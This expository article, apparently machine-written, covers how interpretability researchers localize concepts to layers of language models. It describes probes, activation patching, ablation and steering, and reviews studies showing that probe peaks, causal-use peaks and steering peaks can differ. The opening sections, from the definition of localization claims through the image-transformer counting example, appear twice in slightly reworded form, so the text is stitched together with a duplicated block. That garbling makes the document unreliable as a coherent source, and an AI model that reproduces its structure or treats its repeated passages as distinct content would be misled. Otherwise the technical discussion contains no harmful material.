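# How stable are claims that a concept lives in a particular layer of a language model

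## What it means to say a concept lives in a layer

A localization claim is a statement that a language model holds or computes some concept at a particular layer (one of the repeated blocks that make up the model) or across a range of layers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, publish such claims often. Four have become especially well known:

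- BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents syntax in its middle layers.
- Text-generating models such as GPT-2 store facts in one component, the MLP part, of their early and middle layers.
- An internal signal that separates true statements from false ones is clearest in a model's middle layers.
- Chat models refuse harmful requests by means of a single direction in the space of their internal activations, which researchers extract at one chosen layer.

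The short wording leaves open what exactly somebody measured, and what would count as finding the same thing again in another model.

### Inside a transformer

All four claims concern transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

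Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: in "The dog ran", it can bring information about "dog" to the position of "ran". The MLP part, a small feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token in a single line:

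h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, and the other two terms are what the two parts of layer l add. The equation omits some details, such as the normalization that rescales vectors and the order of the two additions. The attention output is added first and the MLP part works on the result, so MLP(l) depends on what attention has just added (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, a text-generating model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

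The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Information in the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

The residual stream after layer 15, for example, is a sum of 31 vectors: the embedding, fifteen attention outputs and fifteen MLP outputs. Only two of them come from layer 15. A concept that shows up clearly at layer 15 may have entered the stream at layer 4 and stayed. To learn what layer 15 itself does, a researcher has to look at its two outputs or compare the stream before and after it. The stream also has a separate vector for every token, so a measurement has to specify a token position as well as a layer.

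### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. As *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the method, the researcher leaves the original model unchanged, takes its representation of an input at layer l, and trains a second model to map that representation to the property. To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through BERT, saves the vector for each word, labels each word as noun, verb and so on, trains a classifier on some of the words, and tests it on the rest. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) did this with twelve coarse part-of-speech classes on the output vectors of BERT's last layer. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. Repeating the measurement at every layer is called a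 layer scan. The resulting curve of accuracy by layer is a layer profile, and the layer where it is highest is the peak layer.

Belinkov's main reservation about probing is that the probe and the model are trained separately. A good probe score therefore shows that the vector and the property are correlated, but not that the model's own predictions depend on the property.

Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a component by copying that component's activation from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks the method into three runs. Researchers first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, they use the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite one component, such as the MLP output of layer 15, with its saved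 value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Researchers then repeat the third run for every layer and plot the effects.

The direction of copying determines what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Neither result implies the other. The choice of prompts also affects the result, because patching only finds activations that deal with the difference between them. For example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds where the model handles the landmark, and swapping the English sentence for its Italian translation finds where it handles the language.

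Ablation removes or overwrites part of an activation to see what the model can no longer do. The crude version replaces that part with zeros, and a slightly more principled one replaces it with its average over a dataset. Elazar and colleagues removed only specific directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a concept is taken to vary. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing. Removing part of speech from BERT's last layer this way took out 264 directions and reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 94% to 62%. Removing 264 random directions reduced it only to 90%. This control is needed to distinguish a loss of part-of-speech information from general damage.

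Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs, so that h(l) becomes h(l) + v. A common choice of v is the difference in means, which is the average activation over prompts that show the concept minus the average over prompts that do not. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding v also changes what every later layer contributes, because each one computes its contribution from the altered stream through non-linear functions. The resulting change at the output is therefore not simply v.

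*Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at layer 9, where its probes were close to their best for every concept, using the weights of a happiness probe as the steering vector. The model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the effect appeared at layer 9 but faded within a few layers. When a whole range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) ranks evidence from probing above evidence from lightweight methods that only measure the size of activations, and below evidence from causal interventions such as patching. It recommends the lightweight methods for generating hypotheses and the causal ones for definite claims, though it warns that patching can introduce artifacts.

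### Four things "lives in layer 15" can mean

With these tools in hand, the phrase splits into at least four claims.

1. The concept can be read at layer 15: a probe there predicts it well.
2. The model uses the concept at layer 15: changing the relevant activations there changes the output accordingly.
3. The weights of layer 15 store the concept. This is about the trained parameters, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and it comes up mostly for facts.
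4. Layer 15 is the best place to intervene: steering the model or editing its weights works better there than at other layers.

Researchers use the word "localization" inconsistently. In work on steering vectors and probes, it usually means finding the most effective layer or token position, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In work on editing a model's knowledge, it often means identifying the MLP blocks that store a fact. Applying a conclusion from one literature to the other can lead to serious errors, because experiments have found that each kind of claim can hold where another fails.

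A probe can read a concept from a layer even when the model does not use it from that layer onward. Elazar and colleagues could predict from BERT's last layer whether a word begins a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so the result does not rule out use in earlier layers.

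*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner case in small transformers trained on nested brackets, where the correct computation is known. Probes could decode nesting depth, distance, and which bracket is on top of the stack (the one to close next). Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the task, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse.

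A layer can also affect a model's answer when a probe recovers the concept from it only weakly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer image transformer to count objects. In the middle layers, a probe on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count only weakly, yet copying one such patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe on the same kind of patch recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patch did not change the answer. This is a vision model doing a toy task, so I would not use the result to infer where a concept sits in a language model.

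## What it means to say a concept lives in a layer

A localization claim is a statement that a language model holds or computes some concept at a particular layer (one of the repeated blocks that make up the model) or across a range of layers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, publish such claims often. Four have become especially well known:

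- BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents syntax in its middle layers.
- Text-generating models such as GPT-2 store facts in one component, the MLP part, of their early and middle layers.
- An internal signal that separates true statements from false ones is clearest in a model's middle layers.
- Chat models refuse harmful requests by means of a single direction in the space of their internal activations, which researchers extract at one chosen layer.

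The short wording leaves open what exactly somebody measured, and what would count as finding the same thing again in another model.

### Inside a transformer

All four claims concern transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same design but different weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

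Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: in "The dog ran", it can bring information about "dog" to the position of "ran". The MLP part, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token in a single line:

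h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, and the other two terms are what the two parts of layer l add. The equation omits the order of these additions and some other details, such as the normalization that rescales vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attention output is added first and the MLP part works on the result, so MLP(l) already depends on what attention has just added. After the last layer, a text-generating model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

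The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

The residual stream after layer 15 is a sum of 31 vectors: the embedding, fifteen attention outputs and fifteen MLP outputs. Only two of them come from layer 15, so a concept that shows up clearly there may have entered the stream at layer 4 and stayed. To learn what layer 15 itself does, a researcher has to look at its own two outputs or compare the stream before and after it. The stream also has a separate vector for every token, so a researcher has to specify the token position as well as the layer.

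### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's internal activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes training it on the model's representations of inputs at a given layer l. To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through BERT, saves the vector for each word, labels each word as noun, verb and so on, trains a classifier on some of the words and tests it on the rest. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with twelve coarse part-of-speech classes on the output vectors of BERT's last layer. Their probe was right 92% of the time, while always guessing the most common class would be right 32% of the time. Repeating the measurement at every layer is called a layer scan. The resulting curve is the layer profile, and the layer where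 it is highest is the peak layer.

Belinkov's main reservation is that the probe is trained separately from the model. A good score shows that the vector is correlated with the property, but not that the model's own predictions depend on the property.

Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a component by copying that component's activation from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks the method into three runs. Researchers first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, they use the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite one component, such as the MLP output of layer 15, with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Researchers then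 repeat the third run for every layer and plot the effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. The choice of prompts also matters, because patching finds only the activations that deal with the difference between them. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one shows where it handles the language.

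Ablation removes or overwrites part of an activation to see what the model can no longer do. The crude version replaces that part with zeros, and a slightly more principled one replaces it with its average over a dataset. Elazar and colleagues removed only certain directions, which are vectors in activation space along which researchers take a concept to vary. They trained a linear probe for the concept, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another, and continued until the probes did barely better than guessing. Removing part of speech from BERT's last layer this way took out 264 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 94% to 62%. To distinguish the loss of part-of-speech information from general damage, they also removed 264 random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 90%.

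Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs, so that h(l) becomes h(l) + v. One way to compute v is a difference in means, which is the average activation over prompts that show the concept minus the average over prompts that do not. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding v also changes what every later layer contributes, because each computes its contribution from the altered stream through non-linear functions. The resulting change at the output is therefore not simply v.

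In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers picked layer 9, where their probes were close to their best for every domain they tested, and steered the model with the weights of a happiness probe. The model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed that this was because the effect appeared at layer 9 but faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

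Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) ranks probing above light methods, such as measuring the size of activations, and below causal interventions, such as patching. It recommends the light methods for generating hypotheses and the causal ones for definite claims, but warns that patching can introduce artifacts.

### Four things "lives in layer 15" can mean

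The phrase covers at least four different claims.

1. The concept can be read at layer 15: a probe there predicts it well.
2. The model uses the concept at layer 15: changing the relevant activations there changes the output accordingly.
3. The weights of layer 15 store the concept. This is about the trained parameters, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and it comes up mostly for facts.
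4. Layer 15 is the best place to intervene: steering the model or editing its weights works better there than at other layers.

Researchers use the word "localization" in different ways. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it usually means finding the most effective layer or token position in work on steering vectors and probes. In work on editing a model's knowledge, it often means identifying the MLP blocks that store a fact. Applying a conclusion from one literature to the other can lead to serious mistakes, because experiments show that one kind of claim can hold when the other does not.

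A probe can read a concept from a layer even when the model does not use it there. Elazar and colleagues could predict from BERT's last layer whether a word begins a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The deletion only tests whether BERT uses the information from that layer onward, and the researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

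*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner case because it studies small transformers that process nested brackets, a task where researchers can compute the correct mechanism exactly. Probes could read nesting depth, distance, and which bracket is on top of the stack (the one to close next). Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket made it collapse.

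A low probe score also does not rule out a layer's involvement in a model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image transformer fine-tuned to count objects. In the middle layers, a probe on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count only weakly. Yet copying one such patch from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe on the same kind of patch recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patch did not change the answer. Because this was a vision model on a toy task, the result does not show where any concept sits in a language model.

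The layer that stores a fact can also differ from the best layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. For each of 652 facts, they measured how strongly causal tracing, a version of activation patching, pointed to a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. If facts were best edited where they are stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

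Hase and colleagues found that at every layer they tested except the last, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible change. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they suggest. If so, a successful edit at layer 15 is weak evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. Tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a run, so where the weights store it still has to be inferred.

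A layer where a model demonstrably makes a decision can still be a bad place to change that decision. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) applied the same localization procedure and the same intervention to sign errors in mathematics, across five models and two tasks. In all ten combinations of model and task, the model settled on the sign in the last quarter of its layers. Steerability ranged from 4% to 93%, and the model with the best localization was the least steerable.

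### What counts as finding the same layer again

If a study finds a peak at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, anyone repeating it on another model has to decide what would count as the same result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same" mechanism can mean, among other things, the same function, the same moment of emergence during training, or the same position, which may be absolute (always layer 3) or relative (the middle layers). Two models can match in one of these senses and not in another. Trott tracked attention components that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine differently seeded training runs for each size. The components emerged at about the same point in training every time, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, it was usually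 layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

The strictest standard for a claim about layers requires the concept to appear at the same layer index in both models. This standard only makes sense when the models have the same number of layers, for example when the new model differs in its pretraining seed (the random number that fixes its initial weights or data order) or is a later checkpoint (a saved state from further along in training). Even then, it is worth checking how each study numbers its layers, because *Stories in Space*, for example, includes a note that the layer numbers in its figure titles are off by one.

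To compare layers across models of different sizes, researchers usually use relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers. Layer 15 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of 0.47, which falls between layers 37 and 38 in an 80-layer model. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses this scale to compare five Qwen models and six Gemma models. The scale is coarse for small models because one layer is 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model, compared with about 1% for an 80-layer model.

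A looser standard requires only that the peaks fall in the same band, a run of adjacent layers whose scores are statistically indistinguishable from the highest score. Often this is the most the data can support. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scored truthfulness probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. In a Qwen model, the best layer reached 0.967 and the layer the experimenters had used reached 0.961. Probe scores varied little from three eighths of the model's depth upward. A randomly chosen layer would fall in a band that wide five times out of eight, so two peaks that both fall there are weak evidence of replication.

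The weakest standard ignores position and requires only that concepts appear in the same order, such as part of speech before the names of people and places. A match is stronger evidence when there are more concepts, because the order of two would match by chance half the time and the order of five only once in 120.

### Why anyone has to choose a layer

The standard a claim must meet depends on how the layer will be used. A monitoring probe, which scores a deployed model's activations while it runs, needs a layer where the concept can be read. If the concept is readable across a wide band of layers, a three-layer shift in the peak may matter very little, as long as the probe is retrained on the new model. Editing is less forgiving in one respect, because it changes the weights permanently and methods such as ROME fix the layer in advance. Layer 6 became the default for GPT-J because of averaged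 tracing results, a kind of evidence that Hase and colleagues found uninformative about individual edits.

Steering requires a layer where an added vector changes the output, and finding one can take many runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that a full search over layers and steering strengths takes 110 runs. It proposes ranking the layers by d′, a measure of how well the activations for two classes separate, and steering only at the top one. Across three models and a range of behaviours, this recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement with 5 runs, and trying the top three layers recovered 97% with 15. A developer who updates a model every few weeks has to decide each time whether to keep using the old layer or repeat the search.

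## Why probing and intervening can point to different layers

Choosing a steering layer by how well its activations separate two classes works only if the layers where a concept is easy to decode are also the layers where changing it affects the model's output. These layers often differ, partly because of how a transformer passes information from one layer to the next.

### Readable but idle

Information stays in the residual stream until a layer deletes it, so a concept can still be present after the last layer that uses it. If that layer is layer 9, a probe at layer 20 may still find the concept, but changing it there has no effect on the model's output.

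The architecture guarantees some mismatch between probing and intervening at the end of the model. After the last attention step, information can no longer move between tokens, so an early token's vector cannot affect the prediction at a later one. This probably helps explain why Huang and Chang could read the object count from image patches at the end of their model but could not change its answer by copying them.

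*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar case for numbers in a language model. At layer 23, where the internal geometry of magnitude was clearest, pushing the activations along a magnitude direction shifted the model's comparisons by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a random direction. At another layer, the same kind of push shifted them by 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction. These effects are small, and the test used a single direction, so it could have missed other ways the model uses magnitude at layer 23.

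A concept can also be readable before the model starts to use it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a study. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor but never stated their level. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. The researchers then paired conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference between the two conversations' activations at one layer, and measured what share of it registered at the last layer. The share was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8 and 0.86 when they added it at layer 36.

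Part of that rise comes from the measure itself, because a vector added near the end of the model has few layers left to alter it before the final reading, whether or not the model uses it. The effect on the output is better evidence. Late additions replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while additions at layer 8 replaced almost none. However, these results come from one model and a small set of conversations that the model wrote itself.

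### Backups and self-repair

Interventions can mislead in the other direction, by making an important layer look unimportant. Suppose either of two components is enough for the model to answer correctly, a case Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Disrupting one component changes nothing because the other still works, so a scan that disrupts components one at a time misses both. Copying intact activations into an altered run finds both, because restoring either one restores the answer.

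The backup need not be active beforehand. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.
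- The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because replacing an output removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20's attention contribute more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced output was in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

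Self-repair can therefore distort the shape of an ablation profile as well as its height. A middle layer has many layers after it that can compensate when it is ablated, while the last layers have almost none, so a scan will tend to understate the importance of middle layers relative to late ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they disrupted single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, because removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual vector, and normalization then scales up what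 remains.

The effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, normalization scaled up what remained 91% of the time when the replacement came from another text and 100% of the time when it was zeros. Replacing another head's output with zeros could even raise the correct token's logit. Two ablation scans that use different replacements may therefore give different results for the same model.

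### Why deleting one direction does not test necessity

A common way to follow up a probe is to delete its direction and see whether the model gets worse. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

When researchers try to delete a concept from a model's activations, a large drop in accuracy is supposed to show that the model needs the concept, and a drop near zero that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested that assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion.

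The first experiments used small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs. Each network learned one of three tasks: determining whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged (S3), or counting open brackets (Dyck). Training each of the 15 combinations with four seeds produced 60 networks. In 58 of them, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after the deletion.

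Jiang explains this with an example in which a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy, even though y is still there, but doesn't change if it uses the second, even though it needs y. The deletion therefore shows how much the network depends on one particular copy, not whether it needs the concept.

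To test necessity, Jiang used the method of *Amnesic Probing*, deleting directions one after another up to a fixed limit and comparing the loss of accuracy with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and S3, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance, although an appendix lists larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations, while deleting random sets removed at most 3.9%. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the average loss was 46%. In one of its seeds, the network still solved the task after the deletion, even though no linear probe could find the answer.

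The stronger test also has limits. It removes only what a linear probe can detect, and its results become hard to interpret when a concept takes up much of the space. On Dyck, deletion reached its limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space, and deleting 100 random directions from the transformer lowered performance by 59%. The comparison was clearer with 32 directions, where deleting the concept's directions lowered performance by 83% and deleting random ones lowered it by 4%.

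Jiang's result also bears on *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, where deleting the probe's directions for nesting depth and distance had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use depth and distance, unless a new probe also fails to recover them after the deletion. Other interventions in that study suggest that the attention part uses the deleted directions to determine which positions it attends to.

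### Where the peaks fell in *Refit the Probe*

Jiang also compared probe accuracy at every layer of three pretrained models with the drop in accuracy from deleting that layer's probe direction. Jiang fine-tuned each model with four seeds, which cover variation in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. The table numbers layers from 0 and gives each drop as a percentage of the accuracy above chance, with the standard deviation across seeds.

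| Model and task | Probe peak | Drop at probe peak | Ablation peak | Drop at ablation peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 11 of 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M, Dyck | 22 of 23 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 23 of 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 11 of 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 |
| Pythia-160M, S3 | 11 of 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

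At the three Dyck ablation peaks, deleting a random direction did only about 0.3 to 0.5 of damage, so the damage from deleting the probe's direction there is specific to that direction. On parity and S3, Mamba had no layer where deleting the probe's direction did even three times as much damage as deleting a random one.

The paper concludes that, in every pretrained model it studied, the best layer for probing differs from the layer where deletion does the most damage. The table supports a narrower claim, because the two peaks are at different layers only on Dyck. According to a figure caption, the damage also falls to near zero at the last layer in both smaller models, but this is true only of Mamba. Pythia-160M still loses 18.6% there, and its peak at layer 7 is not clearly higher, given four seeds and a standard deviation of 19.

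The probe peaks are also uncertain. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy for bracket depth is at or near its maximum from layer 6 onward. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang avoids such near-ties by taking the first layer within half a point of the maximum. That rule gives layers 6 to 10 for Pythia-160M, depending on the seed, a range that includes the ablation peak at layer 7. For Mamba it gives layers 20 to 23, just after the ablation peak. The clearest evidence that probing and ablation profiles can differ therefore comes from Mamba's last four layers, where the concept stays readable while the damage from deleting its direction falls from 46% to under 1%. Mamba is not a transformer, so this result is little evidence of how often the profiles differ in transformers.

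Probing and intervening can appear to point to different layers because they were mistakenly applied to different vectors. In an earlier analysis, this mistake made it seem that deletion did no damage at any layer of Mamba. One widely used software library returns Pythia's last-layer vector after normalization, while an intervention usually changes it before normalization. Comparing the two profiles therefore requires checking that both use the same vector.

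### Steering has its own profile

The best layer for steering can differ from both peaks above. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering for emotions in three models that take text, audio and images. Probing worked best at a later layer than steering in Qwen2.5-Omni (27 versus 20) and Phi-4-Multimodal (25 versus 15), but at an earlier layer in MiniCPM-o (10 versus 19).

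Their headline figure is that steering is about 26 times weaker at the best probing layer, but this compares steering at one layer with steering at four. Comparing layer 27 alone with layer 18 alone gives a factor of about 7, and the 95% interval for layer 18 just includes zero. In MiniCPM-o, steering four layers at once had no detectable effect, so its best steering layer may not be meaningful.

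Wang and colleagues also conclude that the best steering layer falls between about half and three quarters of the way through any of these models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives reason to doubt that this holds for other concepts. It steered with the difference in means and kept the side effects on unrelated text small at every layer. These are its results for two layers of a 32-layer Llama model:

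| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: probe AUROC | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Truthfulness: steering effect | 0.455 | 0.065 |
| Sentiment: probe AUROC | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| Sentiment: steering effect | 0.300 | 1.097 |

The probes do equally well at both layers, but from the earlier to the later one, steering for truthfulness loses most of its effect, while the effect of steering for sentiment more than triples. The outcome measures may explain some of this difference. The sentiment test scores next words such as "great" and "terrible", which steering at a late layer can directly make more or less likely, while the truthfulness test scores whole answers. The layer where steering has the most effect is therefore specific to the concept and the outcome measure as well as to the model.

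### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Researchers who agree to use interventions must still choose many settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much those choices matter for one behaviour in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went out. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale used circuit discovery, which scores the 32,491 connections between the model's components and keeps those that seem to matter.

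The experiment varied how connections were scored, what replaced a removed connection, how the prompts were altered, which metric was used to judge the circuit, the threshold that set the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to select the prompts. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a written claim. In its simplest form, the claim states only whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

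Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit. Early layers dominated in 47.9% of these circuits, late layers in 43.6% and middle layers in 8.5%. If two of these circuits were picked at random, a different group of layers would dominate in each 57% of the time.

How alarming this is depends on whether all the analyses are equally defensible. Mahale required every setting to come from a published implementation, which is a low bar. It treats methods as equals even when experienced researchers rank them differently. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, prefer replacement values from altered prompts over zeros or averages, because they keep the model closer to its normal operation. The surviving analyses also represent the four metrics unevenly. One metric lost 0.3% of its analyses and another lost 78% because no circuit met the threshold, so the first metric accounts for 52% of the results instead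 of 25%.

Circuit size is a bigger problem. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, while more than a quarter had 10,000, almost a third of the whole model. The smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right, about what guessing between the two names would score, so a careful analyst would probably reject them as explanations. Most of the "early" claims came from large circuits and most of the "late" claims from small ones, so much of the disagreement is between analyses that kept very different amounts of the model.

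When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement about the layers fell from 57% to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The near-even split between early and late therefore overstates how much careful analysts would disagree, but 27% is still a lot for a claim about location. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any of the other six choices, and fixing the seed made almost no difference. The study covers one model and one task, and as of August 2026 Mahale had planned but not run a replication on Pythia-160M. Causal tracing involves similar choices, such as how much noise to add and how many layers to restore at once.

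### Which measurement answers which claim

Each of the four meanings of "lives in layer 15" calls for a different measurement.

| Claim | Measurement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read at layer 15 | A probe at every layer, scored on new data | Many layers may score about the same |
| The model uses the concept at layer 15 | Delete directions until new probes fail, and compare with equally many random directions | Non-linear traces may survive, and later layers may compensate |
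| The weights of layer 15 store the concept | Change the weights of that layer | A successful edit does not show that the concept was there before |
| Layer 15 is the best place to intervene | Try the actual intervention at every layer and score the outcome of interest | The best layer may differ for another concept or outcome |

For the second claim, deletion shows whether the rest of the model depends on what is in the stream at layer 15, but not whether layer 15 computed it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* located the computation in a two-layer model by patching the stream between the parts of each layer. Patching just before the second layer's attention restored almost none of the correct answers, while patching just after it restored all of them, so the decisive step happens in that layer's attention.

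## How picking the best of many layers inflates the result

A researcher who runs a single measurement at every layer usually reports the layer with the highest score. This can introduce two errors. The reported score tends to be too high, because the layer scored highest partly by chance on this test set. The choice of layer can also be arbitrary, because another test set would have produced a different one. Correcting the inflated score does not necessarily make the choice of layer more reliable.

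### A scan of 32 equal layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them would be right exactly 80% of the time on an unlimited supply of test items. A researcher tests each probe on 400 items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a layer's score and its true value, is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02

If the errors in the 32 layers' scores are independent, the highest score averages about 2.07 standard errors above its true value, or about 0.841. The same layer would average 0.80 on fresh items. This difference of 0.041 is called selection optimism.

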